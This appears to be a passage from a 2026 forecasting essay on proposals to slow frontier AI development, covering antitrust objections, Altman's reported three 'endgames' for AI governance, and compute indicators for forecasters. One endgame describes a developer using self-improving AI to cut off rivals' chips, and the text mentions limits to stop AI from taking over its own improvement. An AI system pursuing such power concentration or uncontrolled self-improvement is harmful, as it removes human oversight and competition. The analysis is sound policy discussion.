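The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But before the essay appeared, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had told his staff that some developers might refuse to slow down, according to *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells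 staff* (Ghaffary and Metz).

An agreement to slow down has to include every developer close enough to overtake its members. If the members halve their pace while an outsider six months behind continues at full speed, the outsider catches up in a year. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from a few months to a year, so a slowdown as long as Amodei wants could lose the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how he combines the slowdown with limits on chip exports to China and on distillation, presumably to protect that lead. Followers would also slow down somewhat on their own because they would have less to copy.

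In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto was more confident about China, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that Chinese developers are too far behind to take advantage of a pause. He still expected the plan to fail because President Trump had rejected a slowdown and China's government had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moved towards legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, so its success would depend less on the number of developers. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy on the speed of AI research, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

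### The antitrust objection

The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to improve AI more slowly could count as a restriction. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that an existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection. Amodei asked for a government waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the company didn't expect to need one, since airlines already share sensitive safety information legally. But sharing information about dangers is easier to defend than jointly limiting progress. In July, two senators introduced a bill that would give AI developers some protection when they cooperate on safety.

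Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

Many critics think the safety argument is a cover for reducing competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration took a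 similar view. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden small companies more than large ones.

If the last argument is right, a slowdown could cause further consolidation, which would make the slowdown easier to maintain. A merger would avoid the Sherman Act problem, because a single company can choose its own pace without agreeing on it with a rival. But the companies would first need clearance from the competition authorities, and frontier progress could still speed up if the new owner changed its mind.

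### Altman's three endgames

At a staff meeting in October 2026, Altman discussed combining AI developers. The original account, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, says he presented three proposals that the industry had discussed.

- An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the most powerful systems. Developers would remain separate. Altman reportedly preferred this option.
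- The largest developers would merge, or do their research through a single organisation that supplied new models to partner countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who once proposed an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory.
- One developer would build AI that improves itself, then use the resulting wealth to cut off its rivals' supply of chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this outcome terrible.

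The merger would go further than the industry standards body Hassabis has recently been promoting, according to Sina's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch such a body in late 2026 or early 2027, but Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 4.5 million H100e, 2.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. In the growth model, OpenAI would take about eight months to reach that total by itself. A merged organisation could use the extra compute to move faster. It could also stop adding chips for eight months and still have as much compute as OpenAI would have had by then, which would give it time for safety work. Its choice would depend on who controlled it and how far behind the remaining competitors were.

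The third outcome wouldn't require any growth in the world's compute. The leader's share would rise towards 100% as it bought the chips others needed or blocked access to them, and followers would stop improving long before the leader did.

A voluntary merger still looks unlikely. OpenAI's board approached Amodei about one in November 2023, after dismissing Altman, and Amodei declined. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But in October 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Infobae reports that OpenAI intends to choose within a year which of the three endgames to support.

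### What a forecaster should track

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons why compute growth might depart from its trend: changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Forecasting the effects of mergers and exits also requires knowing how compute is divided among developers and how they use it.

| Quantity | Change to watch for | Effect on forecasts of the best model |
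|---|---|---|
| World compute | Faster annual growth | Faster progress |
| Leader's share of world compute | Stops rising | Slower than the past trend |
| R&D's share of the leader's compute | Falls as customers use more | Slower progress |
| Idle chips at weaker developers | Stronger developers rent them | A single gain, then the old pace |
| Orders for new chips | Suppliers cancel them after a failure | Slower progress, after a delay of a year or more |
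| AI's share of research work | Rises | Faster progress, and larger effects from mergers |
| Limits on pace | Governments permit or require them, and outsiders can check them | Slower progress |

The gap between the two best developers is harder to interpret. If it widens because the leader has found something new, forecasters should expect faster progress. But if the second developer has run out of money, the leader may gain chips while facing less pressure to use them for research. Spending on R&D compute can help show which effect is stronger, and Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts as a listed company.

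Chip rental prices can also mislead forecasters. They rise when the leading developers outbid everyone else, which speeds up frontier progress until there are no users left to outbid. They also rise when factories can't make enough chips, which slows growth for everyone. If rental prices rise while chip sales keep growing at their usual rate, strong demand is the more likely cause, and the forecaster should check whether the leaders' share of computing power is rising. If sales growth falls as rental prices rise, the forecaster should lower the forecast for the world's total computing power.
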